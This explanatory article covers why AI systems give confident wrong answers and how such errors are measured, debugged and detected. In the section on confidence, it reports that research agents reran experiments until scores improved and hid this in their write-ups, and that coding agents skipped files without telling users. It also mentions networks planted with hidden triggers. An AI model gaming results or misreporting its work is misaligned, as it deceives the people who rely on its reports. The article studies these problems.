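# Confident errors in AI systems: detecting, diagnosing and fixing them

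## What a confident error is and why a trained network is hard to debug

A confident error is a wrong output that an AI system produces with high probability, high stated certainty or an assured tone, and with no sign that it may be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and the researchers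 would also have accepted "I don't know".

Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination, which is one kind of confident error. Systems that don't generate text make other kinds. For example, an image classifier might assign the wrong label to a photograph with 99% probability. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". None of the three chatbots abstained.

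### Weights, activations and training

Programmers write the behaviour of an ordinary program directly, but for a learned system they write a general-purpose network and a training procedure, and the network learns its behaviour from data.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, worked with networks small enough to look inside. Each one screens requests for radiotherapy plans and decides whether a request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Eight numbers describing the request go in, pass through two layers of 16 units each, and come out as one score. A positive score means "escalate to the physicist". Every unit in the two layers does the same small calculation:

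output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. The smallest of these networks has 433 weights and biases in all, and people often call the set "the weights". Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every request. The network computes the units' outputs, called activations, afresh for each request.

A mistake in such a system lies in its numbers. One of the hospital rules is to escalate when the spinal cord's dose limit is below the lowest dose achievable for that patient, the "floor". Suppose one unit handles this rule, with a weight of 1 on the floor and −1 on the limit, and with doses in tens of gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). If the bias is 0, the unit switches on as soon as the limit drops below the floor. If the bias is −0.3, it stays at zero until the limit is more than 3 Gy below the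 floor, so it misses impossible requests with a smaller shortfall. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a flaw of exactly this size by training some networks on labels from an outdated rule. Training produced numbers with that effect because they fit the labels, without anyone entering −0.3 by hand.

Language models use the same ingredients on a far larger scale; even a small one has 270 million parameters. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

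Language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. This penalty does not measure whether a sentence is true. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check of the answer. The later stages have reduced hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it persists for statistical reasons and because common scoring schemes reward guessing.

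### Three senses of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability that the network assigns to its output. For an image classifier, this is one number attached to a label. For a language model, it is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the answer. Most users never see it. It is also a slightly imperfect measure of belief, because it applies to a specific string of words, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. For example, "Einstein was born in March" and "Einstein's birth month was March" split the probability of a single claim. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their theory by assuming that each fact has only one wording.

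A chatbot can also state its certainty in words, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "most commonly stands for". It generates these phrases by predicting the next word, as it does the rest of the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that a stated 90% matches the computed probability.

Readers also hear confidence in a text's tone, because fluent grammar and specific detail sound like knowledge even where the text makes no claim about certainty. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Tim Chambers, whose firm ran the test, told NPR that chatbots deliver answers in a "very authoritative, very convincing way".

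The three do not always match. An earlier version of *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, gives an example. The researchers asked an open-source language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A model with nearly all its probability on one date would almost certainly have repeated that date, so the probability behind at least some of these answers must have been modest. But each reply was a date without a hedge, so someone who asked only once could not have known that the probability was modest.

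Reports by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) are a harder case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two agents overstated their results when the research group Epoch AI set them to invent a new training method. They reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. The agents' working transcripts include remarks that the reruns would inflate the scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence, so it may have been worse than an error, but the difficulty for someone reading the write-up is the same either way.

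Confident errors are not rare. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user.

### Calibration

Unlike tone, probability and stated certainty are numbers or can easily be turned into numbers, so they can be checked against results. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues use the older example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

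The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are right and cₖ their average confidence. A made-up set of 100 answers shows the arithmetic:

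| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 38 | 76% | 20 points | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |

The ECE is 14 percentage points, or 0.14, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated system. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the system gave 12 wrong answers at an average confidence of 96%. Even a perfectly calibrated system should get two of every 50 answers wrong at that confidence.

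A low ECE can be misleading. A system that assigns 70% confidence to each of these 100 answers and gets 70 right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the 30 wrong ones. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out, and the ECE changes with where the evaluator places the bin edges. It also depends on which confidence the evaluator uses, since a model's computed probabilities can give a very different ECE from the percentages it states.

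### Debugging a program and debugging a network

Suppose the hospital had written its screening rules as an ordinary program, and someone had left the outdated spinal cord rule in it. The faulty line would read something like `if cord_limit < cord_floor - 3: escalate`. A programmer would reproduce the fault with a request that triggers it, locate the line, patch it by deleting "- 3", and run the test suite to check that nothing else had broken. Each of these steps is possible with a trained network, but in a weaker form.

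Reproducing the fault is the easiest part of debugging the screening network, which returns the same score for the same request every time. A chatbot generally picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so a second attempt may produce a different wrong answer or even the right one. The provider may also have changed the model between attempts. Nusrat and Nusrat accessed the language model in their study, Claude Opus 5.5, under a name that does not specify a version, and they warn that their results describe the model only on the day they tested it. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence until someone has measured how often the model fails.

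Without source code, it is hard for a programmer to locate the fault in a network. The network's weights fully describe its behaviour, but people rarely read them directly. Until recently, nobody could do so without great effort, though that now needs qualifying for very small networks. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the hospital's rules and the raw weights of networks with planted flaws, but no data, tools or way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters.

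The same study shows how far this falls short of reading code. Three of the networks had a hidden trigger, which caused a wrong decision only when the target volume fell within a narrow range, and the language model found one of the three. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers pressing it for a verdict. The faults it found were visible in single units, where a simple statistic could also find them, and the largest network had 4,801 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat also describe an earlier experiment with a language model of 270 million parameters, in which GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights which of two copies had been trained to agree with its user.

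A trained network is hard to debug partly because of its size, but also because its weights are shared. In a program, the spinal cord rule is on its own line, whereas a network uses the same weights to answer every question, and each answer depends on a great many of them.

Sharing also makes errors harder to patch. The conventional repair is to fine-tune the network on correct examples. This fixed every one of the flawed screening networks, but it changed nearly every parameter in them to correct one rule. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and named it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. If the values of one input start to follow a different pattern, the weights on all the other inputs may change. The same can happen when engineers add or remove an input, select different data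 or adjust a training setting. Even switching the default value of one input from 0 to −1 can drastically alter what the whole system does, according to *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024).

The warning that a fix may change "everything" applies especially to retraining. The three-parameter repairs suggest that one fault in a network, at least a small one, can be fixed without changing the whole network. But someone who changes a weight has no list of what else depends on it, whereas a programmer who deletes "- 3" can see which other lines depend on the edited one.

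That makes the last step, running the tests, especially important. A regression is a case that the system handled correctly before a change and gets wrong after it, and a fix to a network can cause regressions far from its target. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 published methods for repairing trained networks under the same conditions. No method gave the best repair while also raising overall accuracy, keeping regressions down and preserving fairness and robustness (staying correct when the input changes slightly). The methods also worked less well on more complex models, which is a bad sign for repairing language models.

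Tests also need a standard of correct behaviour, and for most learned systems nobody has written a complete one. Sculley and colleagues observe that people use machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour as software logic without relying on data. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) traces the "changing anything" principle to this missing design specification.

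The screening networks are an exception, since the hospital's rules fit into a few lines of code. Nusrat and Nusrat could check the networks against those rules on about 400,000 requests, which exposed every planted flaw. Without such rules, the test cases tend to come from the same collection as the training data and to share its gaps. Suppose every request in the collection that breaks the jawbone rule also breaks the maximum-dose rule. A network can then pass every test without having learned the jawbone rule. When a request arrives in which the jawbone alone makes the plan impossible, the network sends it to automated planning, and no physicist looks at it.

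## Why training produces wrong answers stated with confidence

On almost every subject, a language model's training text has gaps like the one behind the jawbone error, and the model usually answers anyway. To explain why, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) often fails to remove them because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess.

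### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

The first half of the argument is a theorem derived in *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025 version). The theorem links two tasks, the first of which is writing. Each plausible statement on a subject belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. A pretrained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the statements in E.

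The second task is a quiz that the researchers call "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random. To take the quiz with a language model, mark an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. The theorem is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

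An example with invented numbers shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose 30% of the errors lie above the cutoff, so the quiz-taker wrongly accepts them. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 30% of the model's output. Suppose also that 40% of the valid items lie below the cutoff. If the model spreads its probability the way the training text does, about 40% of its output must also come from below the cutoff. Nearly all of that 40% is errors, because each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|. In total, at least about 70% of the model's output is wrong. The error rate on the quiz is half that, 35%, because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the items.

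The two subtracted terms account for the two places where this arithmetic was imprecise. One of them, |V|/|E|, allows for the valid statements below the cutoff. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the term is only about half a percentage point. For a true-or-false question, the term is at least 1, which makes the bound useless, so the researchers prove a separate result for multiple choice.

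δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total probability that those statements have in the training text. It is a weak measure of calibration, because a model that gives every statement the same probability can have a δ of zero without having learned anything. Pretraining should make δ small. To see why, suppose the probability of every statement above the cutoff is multiplied by the same factor, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. δ equals the slope of the pretraining penalty as that factor starts to move away from 1. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in the factor in one direction would lower the penalty, so further training can still reduce it.

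A model can escape the bound by fitting the training text badly, which makes its δ large. A model that always answers "I don't know" does this and makes no errors, as does a database with a calculator attached that declines any question it can't answer. In a talk also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. The theorem therefore applies to models that developers have only fitted to text. For those models it is very general, since it does not depend on the type of network or on predicting one word at a time.

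### Facts that appear once

The theorem reduces the question of hallucination to which statements are hard to classify. Spelling is easy to classify because it follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. OpenAI's summary of the paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, compares birthdays to pet photographs labelled with each pet's date of birth. No algorithm could learn to predict these labels for new photographs, because nothing in the picture determines them.

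Researchers can estimate the error rate for such arbitrary facts from the training text by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of a sample made up of one-off items is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people mentioned only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people who are not in the sample. For those people, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts it gets wrong need not be the singletons, since a model may well have memorised a date from a single obituary. The singletons are used to estimate how many people's birthdays never appeared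 in the training text.

The exact bound in *Why language models hallucinate* holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, N the number of training examples and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a point, which leaves 19% before subtracting δ. With a million examples the third term alone is 12 points, and with ten thousand the bound is negative and gives no information. The "at least 20%" figure therefore applies only to very large collections of text, which is what language models train on. The researchers also show that a calibrated algorithm can get its error rate down to about s, so for facts of this kind the bound is close to the lowest error rate such an algorithm can reach.

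The model doesn't write "I don't know" for the missing people because pretraining teaches it to use those words about as often as the training text does. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, and someone writing an obituary normally has the date. The model therefore picks one of many dates, each with a small probability, and writes it in the matter-of-fact style of an obituary. Its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even though every sentence it writes sounds certain. This is consistent with the three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai.

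Giving up calibration does not necessarily prevent these errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied an earlier and simpler version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which covers only statements, not questions. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that was not in its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its training text has missed enough, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating.

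This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for addition, where a model that has learned the method can write a correct sum that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava have ruled out one way to avoid errors on arbitrary facts, but their result is no reason to expect errors wherever a model goes beyond its training text.

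### Errors that more facts would not prevent

Models make some errors even though they have seen every fact they need. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't get the individual letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that V3 was a poor model for the task, since the two models had probably trained on similar data.

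The theorem still applies, because it holds regardless of why the statements are hard to classify. An extreme case is the trigram model, popular in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on.

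Kalai and colleagues briefly describe further causes. A question may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained on many riddles about a pound of feathers may get a small variation wrong. The answer may be too hard to compute, as when someone asks for the content of an encrypted message. The training text may also be wrong, and the model can repeat the error.

In image classifiers, the structure of the network can itself produce unwarranted confidence. Like the hospital's screening networks, many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that such a classifier becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*,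 2019).

The proof relies on such a network dividing the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, inside each of which the score for every class is a straight-line function of the input. An input moving outwards from zero in a fixed direction eventually crosses its last boundary, and from then on each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The network converts the gap between scores into a probability. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. Moving twice as far roughly doubles the gap, so confidence approaches 100% in places where the network has no data. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce a classifier's confidence, only increases the distance at which this happens.

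A photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a fixed range. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to language models, which use a fixed list of tokens and rescale their activations. But it does show that a high probability from a ReLU classifier is not evidence that the training data included something similar.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

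Developers can use post-training to teach a model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. However unsure the model is, guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. The same is true in reinforcement learning if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

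*Why language models hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's summary shows what this does to a ranking, using two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns apply different penalties L for a wrong answer, in points per 100 questions:

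| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of one point or more per wrong answer reverses the order. Even the more careful model scores below zero under these penalties, because it was right on fewer than half of the questions it attempted. It would have done better by abstaining on every question.

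With a penalty, whether to guess depends on the chance p of being right. The expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only if p exceeds a threshold t:

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. Raising the penalty to 9 raises the threshold to 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0%.

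Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions, which are to state the penalty in the question itself (an "open rubric") and to do this in the benchmarks developers already compete on instead of in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that abstains often does well under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does well under others.

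### Do models follow a stated rule?

The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, it used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models received each question with and without the scoring rule. The researchers also tried a simple consistency check, in which they asked each question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed.

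The check can only turn answers into abstentions. It removes some wrong answers, but two conflicting replies may include a right one, which the check also discards. Under plain accuracy scoring, it can therefore lose points but never gain them. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the check should raise the score. At most one of two conflicting replies is right, so a reply picked at random from the pair has at most a 50% chance of being right, which is below the 75% threshold for answering. A developer who looks only at benchmark accuracy would reject the check even if it made the system more reliable.

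There is good evidence that models guess more when the confidence threshold for answering is as low as possible. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to *SimpleQA Verified*, its 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the scores partly measured willingness to guess. With it, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

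Making a model more careful by the right amount is harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several attempts. In RiskEval, models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. In I-CALM, they responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. One group used reinforcement learning with the threshold written into the prompt, but their model remained insensitive to the threshold. Another group had more success training a separate model for each penalty, but this gives up the main advantage of an open rubric.

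A model also needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but not this estimate. Even a model that has the estimate may not use it fully. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, predicted its errors very well. But when the instructions set a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

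Outside tests, hardly anyone tells a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do, so its default behavior matters more. Without instructions, Gemma abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is too low even when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, in which case it should be 50%. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the question and the user, but they settle for stated confidence thresholds because test makers can agree on them.

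### Objections to the incentive explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a point-by-point rebuttal, rejects the idea that models guess because of rewards. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce a continuation and has no built-in way to withhold one, so it can only guess, and changing the rewards cannot help. This goes too far, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an answer like it to 82% of Epoch AI's questions. The rebuttal does have a point about abstaining, since the network has no separate component that checks a sentence against the world before writing it.

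A better objection is that nobody has cleanly separated the effect of rewards from lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but analyse the training objective and run no experiment to tell the two apart. The paper compares requests for real but very obscure sources with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to produce a real citation in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

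*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, likewise lists "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. According to the review, the missing test would randomly assign different rewards to otherwise identical training runs, then count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. Until someone runs this test at scale, the incentive account has weaker support than the theorem about pretraining. The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute, but no one knows how much of the hallucination in released models it explains.

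Wei Xing, a university researcher, accepts that benchmarks reward guessing but argues that customers do too, because they want a confident answer to any question. Working out whether an answer is certain enough also takes more computation than giving it. If Xing is right, companies have reasons to prefer a model that guesses confidently even after benchmarks stop rewarding it.

### Overconfidence after post-training

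Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, as the theory predicts. When OpenAI measured GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, its probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six open models. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and computed the expected calibration error from the probabilities of the options. They tested each model before post-training, after it, and after it with the chat format, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. For the larger model of each family, the errors were:

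| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Averaged over all six, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The reward used in post-training is one likely reason for the added error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave confident replies higher scores whether or not they were right.

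The researchers then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They put each of the four options into the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. The model was more confident when the option appeared as its own reply. The average difference was 16 points when they read its confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

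GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points, and so did the open models on mathematics problems and questions without answer options. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model trust the user's answer more. The two prompts differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other), so some of the effect may come from the phrasing. Whatever the cause, presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it gives a more accurate confidence score without retraining.

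Overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared 11 models' stated confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. The models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are a generation or more behind the current ones. On average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but most were underconfident on easy science questions.

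These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which they could vary only the difficulty. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

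People show the same pattern, and the researchers explain it without assuming vanity. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better: the correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 did worst. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the difficulty of the question.

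## Detecting a wrong answer that the system does not flag

Since models often answer when they should abstain, developers build detectors. A detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong and flags those above a threshold. The simplest detectors only require being able to chat with the model. Others need the model's probabilities, its activations, outside evidence or control over its training.

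### How to score a detector

Confidence scores can rank answers usefully even when they are inaccurate as probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. The researchers removed problems already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The forecasts averaged 62%, but the model settled only 9 problems, or 10%. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70.

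The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pairing each of the nine settled problems with each of the 78 others gives 702 pairs. The settled problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of these pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.71. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an error detector, each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one.

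The AUROC does not determine where to put the threshold. For any threshold, recall is the share of wrong answers the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers it flags. Suppose a detector has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, and 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Of the 840 answers it does not flag, 30 are wrong, so withholding the flagged 16% cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.6%. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector flags 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so seven out of eight flagged answers are right.

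Changing the threshold changes both the error rate and the share of questions answered, which can be plotted against each other as a curve. A hospital and a quiz app could reasonably choose different points on it.

### Asking the model and reading its probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model gave to its own words, averaged over the answer. It works best when answers are short. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The AUROC was 0.81 for trivia answers but only 0.71 for names, dates and similar details in long texts. A low probability may just mean that the model could have worded the same claim in many other ways.

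Researchers at Anthropic proposed a way around this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability it gives to the word "True". The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer, before it proposes one. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

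A user without access to probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The newest models give more accurate percentages, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy at spotting AI-made faces. The worst model tested in June was overconfident by 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to identify who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. Two versions of Gemini 4 did so in about 3% of their answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%. DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right 5% of the time.

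Two models can state the same confidence and differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a worse case, from a task where models had to recognise a teenager's writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no measurable relation to whether it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Stated confidence was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct.

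A developer also can't solve this by picking the most accurate or the newest model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The developer therefore has to set a threshold for stated confidence separately for each model, using questions like those it will be asked in use.

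### Comparing the meanings of several answers

The model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai gave itself away by changing its answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of inconsistency into a score. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the same question about ten times, letting the model pick its words at random according to their probabilities.
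2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group. A language model makes these comparisons.
3. Calculate how widely the probability is spread over the groups.

The formula for the third step is:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning c. It is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers with that meaning, rescaled so that the probabilities of all meanings add up to 1. If the provider does not reveal probabilities, the share of samples with each meaning works about as well.

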